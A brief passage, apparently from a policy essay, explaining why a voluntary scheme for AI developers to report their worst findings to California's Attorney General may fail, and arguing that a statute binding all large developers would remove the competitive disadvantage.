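The design also fails if the Attorney General does nothing, or if a controlling shareholder replaces the directors and rewrites the charter. But it is most likely to fail because no developer adopts it. California's Attorney General is already suing OpenAI, and a company that volunteers to send him its worst findings takes a legal risk that its competitors avoid. A statute would remove that disadvantage by putting every large developer under the same duty.
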